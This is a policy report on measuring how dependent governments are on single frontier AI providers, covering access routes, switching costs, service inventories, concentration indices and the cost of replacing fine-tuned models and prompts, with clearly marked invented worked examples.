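# Measuring how dependent governments become on a single frontier AI provider

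## What it means for a government to depend on one AI provider

A frontier AI provider is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available and sells access to them. The best known are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google (maker of Gemini). *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) observes that a small number of such companies, most of them in the United States and China, dominate the field. Government offices buy access to these models to answer letters, write software and summarise files, and armed forces use them to sort intelligence.

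Governments mostly rent frontier AI models, and whoever controls a rented service can end it. In June 2026 Anthropic, acting on a US government order, switched off its two most advanced models for every customer worldwide, including foreign public offices. In this report, dependence means how much a government would lose, and for how long, if one provider's models became unavailable. Measuring it has to start with how a model reaches the office that uses it, because that determines who can switch it off.

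### Four routes to a model

The simplest route is the provider's own interface, either a chat window in a browser or an API (application programming interface) that lets the office's software send text to the provider's computers and receive the model's answer. The model runs only on the provider's machines, so the provider can stop it at any moment, for one customer or for all. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, reports that in May 2026 Anthropic could throttle, suspend or terminate an organisation's access for breaking its usage policy. The company had not published its full criteria and had documented no appeal process. The survey also reports that OpenAI warns customers before it retires a model, but the notice period varies and customers have to move their own systems.

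Many offices buy access to models through a cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft, rather than directly from the developer. The cloud company already hosts their files and resells models from several developers on the same bill. It can end the service by closing the account, and the developer can end it by withdrawing its model from the cloud company's catalogue. Buying this way can also make an office look better protected than it is. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that several nominally separate models may run on the same cloud, and an office that rents three of them there still loses all three if its account closes.

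An office may also buy a finished product that contains another company's model, and may not know whose. A large example is the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform that the US military uses. Taxpayers paid for its development, but the software company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military, and its tools include models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Claude reached American defence and intelligence agencies in a similar way, through a partnership of Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services that Open Magazine's *The Claude War* dates to November 2024. Any company in such a chain can interrupt the service. The product's maker can sometimes restore it by switching to another model without changing the customer's interface. End users do not see these arrangements. The Straits Times' *Is Singapore ready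 for an AI outage?* (2026) describes a hypothetical traveller whose AI assistant stops halfway through checking a suspicious bank transaction because the model behind it is no longer available.

The government gains the most control when a copy of the model runs on its own network, as it does for classified work. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed and cannot see what they do there, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In an earlier court statement, quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), the company said it could supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Anthropic had reason to stress these limits because it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. But a developer that cannot stop a deployed copy can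 still decline to supply the next version, so the copy slowly falls behind.

A government can remove even that leverage by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which AI-based public services ran effectively on an organisation's own premises with modest computing power and money, although that result may not extend to work that needs the strongest models. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, points out that a locally hosted model may still need foreign chips, software tools and updates.

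### Being hurt at once and staying hurt

A government can use an AI provider heavily without depending on it. *Power and Interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), a standard work of international relations theory, compares a country that imports all its oil with one that imports furs, jewellery and perfume of equal value. Only the first would be in trouble if the imports stopped. Similarly, a ministry that uses a model to polish thousands of press releases a day would hardly notice losing it, while an emergency line that uses one to sort two hundred calls a day might fail callers within the hour. Concentration, meaning how much of the use or spending goes to a few providers, also differs from dependence, since an office can give all its business to one provider and still be able to leave in an afternoon.

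Keohane and Nye divide the harm from an outside shock into sensitivity, which is the harm a country suffers before it changes its policies in response, and vulnerability, which is the harm that remains afterward. Their example is two countries that each import 35 per cent of their oil. A price rise affects both equally at first, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

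For an everyday example, suppose Ana and Tom take the same train to work every day, and one Monday the line closes for four weeks. In the first week, both arrive an hour late each day. After that, Ana gets a seat in a neighbour's car and loses ten minutes a day, while Tom has only a slow bus and loses fifty. By the end of the closure, Ana has lost seven and a half hours and Tom seventeen and a half. They relied on the railway equally, and a survey of passengers on the first Monday could not have shown any difference between them.

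Ranking countries by the immediate cost of a disruption can give the opposite order from ranking them by total cost. Keohane and Nye draw three countries' costs as curves over time after an oil shock, with the area under each curve showing the total. Country A's costs are the highest at first, but a change of policy brings them almost to zero by the third period. Country B's costs start lower but persist, so its total is higher. Import shares are also not enough to measure vulnerability. The United States imported about 85 per cent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but Keohane and Nye decline to infer any vulnerability from that figure without knowing how much money and time substitutes would require. Similarly, a finance ministry can't tell how vulnerable it is if it knows only that 85 per cent of its AI spending goes to one company.

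Whether sensitivity, the first part of the harm, counts as dependence is disputed. *Interdependence and power* (Baldwin, 1980) traces the word through dictionaries and the work of economists and finds that, in world affairs, it has nearly always meant a relationship that would be costly to break. By that definition only vulnerability is dependence, because sensitivity implies nothing about the cost of leaving. This is reasonable for trade, where a bad first month can average out over a decade. It fits public services less well, because a missed emergency call stays missed even if the service soon recovers. An oil importer can also fill tanks before a crisis, whereas an office that rents a model over the internet has no reserve when the connection closes. The definition of dependence given above therefore counts both the size of the loss and its duration.

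Technology is only one influence on how quickly the loss shrinks. Keohane and Nye list political will, governmental ability and resources as others, and they attribute the slow American adjustment to the oil shocks after 1973 to a lack of domestic consensus. If a ministry's security office needs five months to approve a rival model, that model does little to reduce the loss during those months, even if it performs just as well.

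### How leaving gets expensive

The switching cost of a service is the money, time and quality lost in moving it from one provider to another. *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, a 2007 handbook chapter by Farrell and Klemperer, describes how these costs tie buyers to early choices when products are incompatible, even after circumstances have changed. Sellers compete hard for new customers with introductory offers and price wars, because a customer who cannot easily leave will be worth more later. A low price on the first contract may therefore be a poor guide to what the service will cost in the fifth year.

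Suppose a passport office starts using a model to draft replies to emailed questions (the office and its figures are invented). In the first month, a small program sends each question to the model with two pages of instructions, and a clerk corrects the draft. The office could change provider in ten staff-days by editing a few lines of the program, adjusting the instructions and comparing some sample replies from the old and new models.

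By the second year the office has done several sensible things. It has fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on the office's own past replies. It has connected the model to the appointment system through the provider's own tools and moved its archive into the provider's storage. Sixty clerks have learned which drafts to trust. Leaving would now take:

| Task | Staff-days (invented) |
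|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a new model | 40 |
| Rebuilding the links to other systems | 90 |
| Moving the archive | 30 |
| Security approval | 60 |
| Training sixty clerks for a day each | 60 |
| Testing | 20 |
| Total | 300 |

The office may still be answering as many emails as in the first month, but its switching cost has grown thirtyfold without anyone deciding that it should. Tran gives a similar list for a real departure from a cloud provider, and concludes that a state can keep full legal authority over a service and still have no practical way to change its supplier without disrupting delivery.

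Staff-days also understate the delay because some tasks have to wait for others. The office cannot train clerks on a system until security approves it, and hiring more people will not shorten that wait. The delay also gives power to whoever can cut off the service. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that leverage in supply bottlenecks generally comes from switching costs, stockpiles and the time needed to qualify or build an alternative, as well as from market share.

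### Planned exits and cutoffs

A customer's use of a provider can end in a planned exit, which the customer chooses, or in a cutoff, which the provider or a government with power over it imposes. Much of the difference in disruption comes from the notice period, the time between learning that access will end and losing it. If the passport office needs four months to move and has six, it spends 300 staff-days on the move and the public notices nothing. With no notice, it spends the same 300 and also goes four months without the service, or with clerks typing replies by hand.

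Whether the loss of a provider counts as a planned exit can depend on whose perspective is taken. When the US administration blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, the government was ending its own use of Claude, so the removal was a planned exit. But the military units that had built their work around the model had not chosen to lose it, and in October Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

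Cutoffs differ by who decides on them. A provider may act alone, by suspending a customer, retiring a model or withdrawing from a project. In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir soon took over the contract. A customer can prepare for such decisions by negotiating notice periods and penalties into the contract.

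Contracts offer much less protection against a government's order. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude from the June 2026 withdrawal that an administrative order can remove a model offered through a commercial interface at any time, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy. Ordinary plans for supplier failure had missed this risk, because the supplier is still operating but cannot restore the service. The legal basis for the June order was untested, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

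The distinction also changes what counts as a good substitute. A second American provider protects a European ministry in a dispute with the first, but offers much weaker protection against action by the US government. This is especially so if, according to reports cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Chinese models carry a similar risk from the Chinese government, although a ministry can keep running an open-weight model it has already downloaded.

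A service can also end because its provider is in financial distress. *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, published in Internet Policy Review, warns that whether such a provider keeps operating may depend on lenders, investors and data-centre operators, none of whom signed the government's contract. Measures of dependence should group this risk with the provider's own decisions, because the government has to do the same work to replace the service, but a penalty clause offers little protection against a company that cannot pay.

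### What to measure, and who needs it

Measurement starts with a list of the government services that rely on each provider, including those that use its models through a cloud company or as part of another product. An auditor is well placed to check the list, because departments tend to report the contracts they signed and overlook models inside software they bought for other reasons.

The next measure is the cost of leaving the provider, with separate estimates for replacing fine-tuned models, rebuilding workflows and moving stored data. Procurement offices need these estimates before they renew a contract, while they can still ask for longer notice or for data in a portable format. The estimates then have to be checked against real events: the US government's removal of Claude, the sanctions that cut Russia, Iran and Venezuela off from foreign technology, and the June 2026 withdrawal.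 Auditors can use the same cases to challenge a department whose estimate looks too low.

Staff then test the fallback, which is the model, older system or manual process that takes over when the main model is unavailable. They turn off the main model and time the recovery. Defence staff have the most direct use for the result, because a commander needs to know how many days a unit can work without the model, whatever a replacement would cost.

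The last step combines the results into exposure, the expected loss from cutoffs given how likely they are, how long they last and how long a replacement takes. A finance ministry can compare that figure with the price of a second supplier or of a model on the government's own machines. Governments could also use it to act on a University of Surrey recommendation that they include the loss of frontier AI in their national risk registers and procurement terms.

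## Listing the services that rely on each provider

The inventory on which the later estimates build has one row for every government service that uses a frontier AI model.

From here on, the worked examples use an invented government and invented figures. The government buys models from three American companies, Providers A, B and C. Of the money it spends on models, directly or through suppliers, 70 per cent ends up with A, 20 per cent with B and 10 per cent with C. Its benefits agency receives 20,000 letters a day from claimants. A model from Provider A, which the agency has fine-tuned on its past correspondence, sorts each letter and drafts a reply for a clerk to check.

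### One row for each service

The agency's row could look like this:

| What to record | The benefits agency's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Service | Sorting claimants' letters and drafting replies |
| Model and version | Provider A's March release, fine-tuned by the agency |
| Host | A commercial cloud company |
| Contract route | Through the cloud company, with no direct contract with Provider A |
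| Users | 300 clerks, and the senders of 20,000 letters a day |
| Criticality | Benefit payments start to run late after 3 days |
| Fallback | Clerks sort and write by hand; nobody has tested this |

Each row describes a service rather than a contract, because one contract may cover thirty services and one service may need three contracts. The row includes the model version because a provider can retire one release and keep selling the rest, and the agency's fine-tuning applies only to the March release. It also lists the host and the contract route to show which other companies could interrupt the service.

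Criticality is the hardest entry to get right. If departments grade their own services as high, medium or low, one department's "high" may be another's "medium", and nobody can add the grades up. The agency instead records how long each service can be unavailable before someone is harmed. These times can be compared across departments, and later with the number of days a replacement would take.

Few people can fill in a whole row alone. The manager of the letters team knows what happens when replies are late, the technical staff know the host, and the procurement staff know the contract. A half-hour meeting of the three will probably produce a better row than a questionnaire sent to one of them. They also have to update the row when the contract or the model changes, or it will soon be out of date.

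### Finding models inside other products

A list of services is most likely to miss those that use a model built into another product or service. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reports that New York State's public inventory of its agencies' AI systems omits the Office of Children and Family Services, although the office had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI software to monitor and train its caseworkers. The inventory also omits the chatbots used by at least seven county social services departments, although those departments work closely with a state agency. In both cases, a body outside the state agency ran the software. If the model behind a county's chatbot became unavailable, state officials might first learn of it from callers.

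The US military's use of Claude through Palantir can leave the same kind of gap. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* mentions Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Claude this way in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An inventory built from the names on contracts would list that use under Palantir rather than Anthropic.

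The simplest check is to ask every software supplier which functions would stop immediately if Provider A's models became unavailable. This works better than asking whether a product "uses AI", since a yes doesn't show which provider the product relies on or which functions would fail without it. Some suppliers will not know what their own suppliers use, so each has to put the same question to its suppliers. New contracts can require suppliers to name the models and hosts they rely on and to report any change.

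Data protection records can also help identify which services rely on a provider. Under EU and UK law, a supplier that handles personal data for a public body needs that body's authorisation before it passes the data to another company. The supplier's list of these companies, known as sub-processors, should therefore include the model provider if the provider receives personal data, for example in letters or case files. The list won't include providers whose models handle no personal data or run on the supplier's own machines.

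The government can also use its own records to find services that rely on a provider. Network logs show traffic from office computers to the provider's servers, including traffic from staff who use a chatbot without approval. They do not show requests that a supplier's servers send to the provider. Cloud bills can show charges for models that no contract names.

In the invented government, the ambulance service buys call-transcription software from a small local firm. Nobody had listed it as an AI service. When asked, the supplier disclosed that the software ran on Provider A's model and that call notes would stop within seconds if the model were withdrawn.

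### What governments know about their own use

A UK minister told Parliament in November 2026 that the government does not centrally track which AI models its departments use. Individual departments can sometimes answer for themselves. That month the MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, whether it used any open-weight model published by a developer based in China, and it answered no in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The Foreign Office gave a narrower answer to the same question in UK Parliament's *China* (2026), saying that it does not make such models available to staff on its cloud platforms, which leaves open whether a supplier's product contains one.

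Departments also differ in what they record internally. A freedom of information request to the UK Ministry of Defence showed that it keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*).

A more specific freedom of information reply showed that ten of the eleven AI tools at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the UK government's work, ran on US models. Officials withheld the continuity plans, so the public can fill in the model column for these tools but not the fallback column. That secrecy could be justified, because a list of untested fallbacks would help an attacker. An audit office or a parliamentary committee could still read the plans in confidence.

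The United States publishes far more. With limited exceptions, federal agencies must list their AI uses every year and post those they can release, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports that the 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, more than double the previous total. Agencies classed 445 of these as "high-impact", including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. GovExec (2026) found that Microsoft's products dominated the software that agencies named, with 102 uses running on a version of its Copilot assistant, and that Claude also appeared frequently.

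The vendor information is much less complete than these totals suggest. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* found that agencies had filled in the vendor for only 115 of the 445 high-impact systems. Some of those entries, such as "Vendor proprietary", "AI Service Provider" and "Law Enforcement Sensitive", name no company. Agencies also enter the same company under different names. A ranking of the vendors behind high-impact federal AI therefore covers at most about a quarter of the systems, and the mix of vendors behind the rest may be quite different.

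Even a properly completed entry can fail to identify the model behind a service. The US International Trade Commission, a small trade agency, names a product for each use in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026). The product for sorting emails and writing first drafts is "M365 Copilot", but Microsoft decides which models run behind Copilot. An official could not tell from this entry whether a withdrawal of OpenAI's models, or of Anthropic's, would affect the commission.

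The federal "high-impact" label covers AI uses whose output could significantly affect people's rights or safety. It is therefore based on the harm an AI error could cause, not on how much a service depends on the AI to keep running. A clinic might have to stop work if the model behind its appointment system became unavailable, even if that system had never received the label.

Some of these faults also appeared in earlier inventories. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the inventories of 20 agencies for the 2022 fiscal year and found that only five gave comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two inventories included uses that agencies later decided were not AI.

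Australia's national agencies have had to publish transparency statements about their use of AI since February 2025. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* counts statements from 112 of 126 agencies, with 11 exempt and three outstanding. Compliance is high, but a transparency statement is not a list of services and their providers.

### How contract values and licence numbers mislead

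Contract records seem to avoid these gaps, since they are public and name a supplier. Tussell, a firm that sells data on UK government contracts, counted 2,224 AI contracts worth £5.2 billion awarded by public bodies between January 2018 and October 2026 (Piggott, 2026, *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker*). Of that, £1.18 billion came in 2025 and over £1.5 billion in the first ten months of 2026.

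Microsoft is the largest supplier, with £1.03 billion. Of this, £1 billion comes from a 2021 contract for a supercomputer at the Met Office, the national weather service. Without that contract, Microsoft would fall out of the top ten. Hochtief, a German construction company, is fourth with £300 million, exactly the total for Blackpool Council in the list of buyers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not in the top ten, but British services may still use their models inside products bought from Microsoft, Palantir or a consultancy.

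Tussell finds AI contracts by searching titles and descriptions for keywords, and Piggott concedes that deciding what counts as AI is highly subjective. As a result, the totals change considerably. In February 2026, *Public Sector AI Market Analysis 2026* (Pollard, 2026) gave Tussell's count for 2025 as 435 contracts worth £699 million. By November, the tracker had 520 contracts worth £1.18 billion for that year. The 2024 total has also grown, from £468 million in Computing's *UK government has awarded £573m in AI contracts this year* to £582 million in the tracker. Contracts discovered late may explain part of the change.

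Some of the deals run for several years, according to Computing, so a contract's value can't be treated as one year's spending either. Some use doesn't appear in contract records at all. When a department switches on a model in the catalogue of a cloud company it already pays, it signs no new contract, so there is no award to count. The Next Web (2026) reports that 95 per cent of UK public bodies were already buying from the largest cloud companies in 2023/24, so almost all of them could get models this way.

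Licence numbers have a different fault, which is that they count people who may open a program. The trade commission's inventory gives "1-100" licences or users for the same Copilot product beside several uses. Adding those entries together would probably count the same staff several times. Systems that send text to a model automatically may need no personal licences at all, as the invented government's full inventory shows:

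| Service (all figures invented) | Provider | Share of model spending | Staff licences | Harm begins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant for all departments | A | 55% | 60,000 | 2 months |
| Benefits letters | A | 12% | 0 | 3 days |
| Ambulance call notes | A | 3% | 0 | 1 hour |
| Coding assistant | B | 20% | 2,000 | 3 weeks |
| Translation of web pages | C | 10% | 40 | 2 months |

Measured by spending or licences, the office assistant is by far the most important service. If it stopped, its users would complain but would write their own emails. The ambulance call notes service accounts for 3 per cent of spending and no licences, but its loss could hurt someone sooner than the loss of any other service.

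### An index of concentration

Once a government has such a list, it can measure how far its use gathers in a few providers. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one provider's share in per cent. A single provider with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, while four equal providers give 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones, so adding a dozen tiny providers hardly changes the result. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized providers that would produce the same score. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the measure in 1945, the year he published a book on how large states turn their trading partners' dependence into political power. US competition authorities now use it to judge mergers and treat a market above 1,800 as highly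 concentrated.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index for each layer of the AI supply chain, from models down to minerals. These are some of the values as of July 2026:

| Layer | What the shares measure | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by company | Usage on one platform | about 1,150 |
| Frontier models, by company | Number of models released | about 500 |
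| Frontier models, by country | Number of models released | about 5,500 |
| Cloud computing | Revenue | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Market share | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Market share | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Market share | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Market share | 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | Production by country | 9,804 |

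The models are among the least concentrated items when counted by company, but highly concentrated when counted by country, because most of their developers are American or Chinese. Akimitsu concludes that competition among AI companies matters less than the supply of chips and refined minerals, which merger law cannot reach. For a government worried about a cutoff, however, dependence on a provider is more urgent, because an order against that provider could stop its models the same day. If chip packaging stopped, providers would struggle to add capacity, but the models already running would keep working.

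The figures have several limits. The usage shares cover a single day, 20 July 2026, and come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Its customers like to switch between models, so the shares probably understate how firmly a typical ministry sticks to one. Cloud revenue stands in for installed computing capacity, and the chip figures include analysts' estimates. The 2026 country figure is based on only 23 models released by July. Akimitsu also leaves out the squared shares of small suppliers that the sources group together, so each value is a lower bound.

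The low score for model usage also overstates how much choice many governments have. Chinese developers account for about 66 per cent of the usage in that count. The Department for Work and Pensions says it uses no Chinese open-weight models, so it is choosing from little more than the remaining third.

A market's concentration index can differ greatly from that of every buyer in it. If ten ministries with equal budgets each buy from a single, different provider, the market scores 1,000, which a competition authority would consider competitive, but each ministry scores 10,000.

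### Which count answers which question

The invented government's spending shares give 70² + 20² + 10² = 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400, which is equivalent to having fewer than two equal-sized providers. A procurement office can use this figure before a price negotiation to see how much of its budget is tied up with one seller. The figure is a poor guide to the effects of a cutoff, because most of the money goes to an office assistant that people could do without.

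An emergency planner who wants to know what would stop if a provider withdrew needs to count only critical services. If a service is critical when losing it would cause harm within a week, only the benefits letters and the ambulance call notes qualify. Both run on Provider A, so the index is 10,000. That figure can change sharply when a single supplier changes the model inside its product without announcing it.

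The index is also 10,000 when the government counts by the provider's home country, because A, B and C are all American. This count matters for a foreign ministry or a security service because it shows how much a single government's order could affect. The same method works for cloud hosts, where the risk is that a host closes the government's account.

British concentration figures vary widely depending on whether they are calculated by supplier, by the supplier's home country or by the model's home country. The squared shares of Piggott's ten largest suppliers sum to about 730, and including the smaller ones could not raise the index much above 800. This is equivalent to UK public bodies buying AI from twelve to fourteen equal suppliers. Grouping the same contracts by the supplier's home country gives about 3,700, because American firms won £2.28 billion and British firms just under £2.2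 billion. Grouping the Cabinet Office's eleven tools by the model's home country gives more than 8,200. The contract data cannot show that last kind of concentration, because they count a British consultancy that installs an American model as British.

Lowering the index does not by itself make a government safer. Suppose the benefits agency moves its letters from Provider A to Provider B. The spending shares become 58, 32 and 10 per cent, and the index falls from 5,400 to 4,488. Counted by critical services, it halves from 10,000 to 5,000. The ambulance call notes still stop if A withdraws, and the letters now stop if B does. The government no longer risks losing both services when one company withdraws, but two companies can now interrupt a critical service where only one could before. A second model on standby to take over the letters would help the agency more. It would appear in the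 inventory's fallback column but would not change the index while it stood idle.

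## Pricing the replacement of a fine-tuned model

The benefits agency runs its letters service on Provider A's March release, which it fine-tuned on its own past correspondence. To keep the service going on another company's model, it would have to reproduce the effect of that tuning. The cost would depend mostly on what data the agency saved while the old model was still running.

### How fine-tuning works

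A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine which words it produces. To fine-tune one, the agency collects claimants' letters, each paired with a reply that an experienced clerk approved. Training software runs each letter through the model, compares the model's wording with the approved reply, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that reply more likely. After thousands of these adjustments, staff test the model on a held-out set of letters left out of training, because it could score well on the training letters simply by reproducing their replies.

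Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a great deal of memory. A cheaper and very common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. Each layer of a model multiplies its input, x, by a large table of numbers, W. LoRA adds two narrow tables, A and B, so that the layer's output becomes

Wx + BAx

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, together they contain 128,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. The A and B tables for all the layers make up an adapter. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that adapt to a phone's owner, describes an adapter of 17.4 million parameters for a model of 1.7 billion. It takes up 35 megabytes, about as much as ten photographs.

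### Why an adapter fits only one model

An adapter is a set of corrections to one model. Suppose a number inside the old model comes out as 7 when it should be 10 to produce the clerks' replies, so training adds a correction of +3. If the same number comes out as 9 in the next release, the old correction raises it to 12 instead of 10. The new release may also have no matching place for the correction. For example, Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese open-weight model, has 28 layers, while its successor Qwen3.5-2B has 24, most of them of a different kind.

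Chen and colleagues trained models to tag films the way each of 19 users would, choosing from 15 tags. They then moved each user's adapter to an updated model with the same structure, so the adapter still loaded. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average, and 23 per cent of the answers that had been right before the update changed. An agency would notice these changed answers more than the average fall in accuracy, because its clerks would have to recheck kinds of letter that they had learned to trust the model to handle.

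An old adapter is still of some use with a new model. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 further on medical papers, product reviews and other text, and attached an adapter made for the original. Each updated model did worse with the adapter than the original had, but better than with no adapter. When they started the retraining from the old adapter, they reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) converts an adapter from one model family to another without training data.

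Both methods need the parameters of the old and new models, which closed providers do not release. An office that runs open-weight models can use them, but the benefits agency cannot use either.

### What a customer can keep

When a customer tunes a closed model, the tuned model stays on the provider's or the cloud company's machines. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes a separate copy of the model that only the customer can use, but it runs inside Amazon's cloud. Microsoft (2025) added a way to copy tuned models between regions of its own cloud, which protects a customer if a data centre fails, but not if Microsoft or the model's developer withdraws the service. Even a customer who obtained the adapter file could not use it without the original model.

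OpenAI's services agreement for US government buyers, which the federal purchasing agency approved in April 2026, gives the customer ownership of the text it sends and receives, but not of the services themselves. When the agreement ends, OpenAI deletes the customer's content within thirty days unless the law or a written agreement requires otherwise. If OpenAI discontinues a service, it refunds any unused fees, which do not include the staff time spent on tuning.

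The agency can therefore keep these things, provided it stores them itself:

- the letters paired with approved replies
- the held-out letters and the clerks' grades
- the written instructions that go to the model with each letter
- a log of past failures and how staff corrected them

An agency replacing a fine-tuned model loses both the tuned parameters and the underlying model. Anything it stored only in the provider's tools also counts as lost. For example, OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its tools for running tests and its feature that stored customers' reusable instructions. It advised customers to move the instructions into their own software.

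Contracts may also restrict how some of the kept material can be used. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers from using the model's output to develop competing AI models. It makes exceptions for tuning OpenAI's own models and for models that mainly classify data, as long as the customer does not distribute them. Anthropic's terms for US government buyers and for schools also forbid using its services to train competing models without its approval.

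If Provider A's terms resemble OpenAI's, the agency could train its own letter-sorting model on A's past decisions. Training a rival's model on A's drafts is riskier, and a lawyer would have to decide whether a model that writes benefit letters competes with A. Replies that clerks approved have the same problem, because after two years most of them began as A's drafts. Replies that clerks wrote before the agency adopted the model avoid it, but they describe older benefit rules. The agency should therefore mark each saved reply as written by a clerk or begun by the model.

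### When the provider retires the model

A fine-tuned model can also become unavailable without any dispute, because the provider retires its base model. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which also shuts down their fine-tuned versions. That is three months' notice, whereas the company's stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

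Customers of OpenAI's self-service tuning will not be able to repeat the work on a newer model either. The company closed the platform to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers lose the ability to start training jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before those models close. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer with a tuned model in daily use asks whether it will stop on the base model's shutdown date in October 2026, and whether Google plans to offer tuning for any newer model. Shankaran, the founder of a company that sells voice agents, writes that Anthropic offers no tuning for Claude models later than Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from 2024.

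A fine-tuned model's retirement date also depends on the host. On Microsoft's cloud, fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 release of GPT-4o run until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than on OpenAI's own service. Microsoft ends training before deployment, so for a time a customer may be running a model it can no longer retrain. The company keeps a separate schedule for its US government cloud. On AWS, requests to a retired model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider, and AWS does not automatically move the customer to a newer model.

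An agency can measure switching costs each time its provider retires a model by recording the staff-days it spends moving to the new release. It can then compare this figure with its estimate for changing providers. The measured figure will usually be lower, because the contract, the security approval and most of the software stay the same.

### Moving the instructions

The written instructions, or prompt, are the easiest part to move to another provider, but they may not work as well there. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of quality when a prompt moves between models as common and severe. In other experiments, average losses were smaller, with a few bad cases.

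*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took prompts that software had optimised for one model and tested them on others, which had to judge whether one statement follows from another. Most transfers made no difference or did harm, and accuracy fell by 1.4 per cent on average. Results were better on chess puzzles, where *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that 31 of 49 transfers between models raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two had no effect. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases the unoptimised prompt did better. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts as far as possible while they still worked on one model, then ran them on five others. Most still worked, but the prompt shortened for one model failed on all five others.

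An average loss of a point or two would hardly matter to the benefits agency, but a prompt that failed completely would. The agency can't tell which it faces until it tests its own prompt on its own letters.

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) gives the most useful figures on repair. Its task is close to office work. The model reads a product's description and fills in a form with its size, colour and other attributes. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's entries that were right with the share of possible entries it found. A perfect score is 100.

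| Model | Old prompt, word for word | Prompt rewritten by software | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.05 | 76.50 | 1.45 |
| Nova Pro | 74.84 | 76.28 | 1.44 |
| Nova Premier | 77.47 | 77.94 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.70 | 78.26 | 0.56 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.92 | 77.49 | 0.57 |

The stronger models' scores fell less when the prompt was not adapted to them. Task descriptions carried over well, but rules about the format of the answer needed rewriting for each model. Experts rewriting prompts by hand got almost the same scores as the software, but Venkataraman and colleagues, who were testing their own tool, put the manual work at about 60 person-days per model, against two days of supervision with the software. The 60-day figure looks like a rough estimate rather than a timed result, since they give the same number for all five models compared.

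The rewritten prompts also cost more to run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the cost per item rose from 5.1 to 16.2 cents for a gain of about half a point.

### Whether a newer model makes the tuning unnecessary

The agency might not need to reproduce the tuning if an untuned model from late 2026 writes better letters than a tuned one from two years earlier. Sawers (2026), writing on a software company's blog, reports OpenAI's retreat from fine-tuning and argues that stronger general models reduce the need for it.

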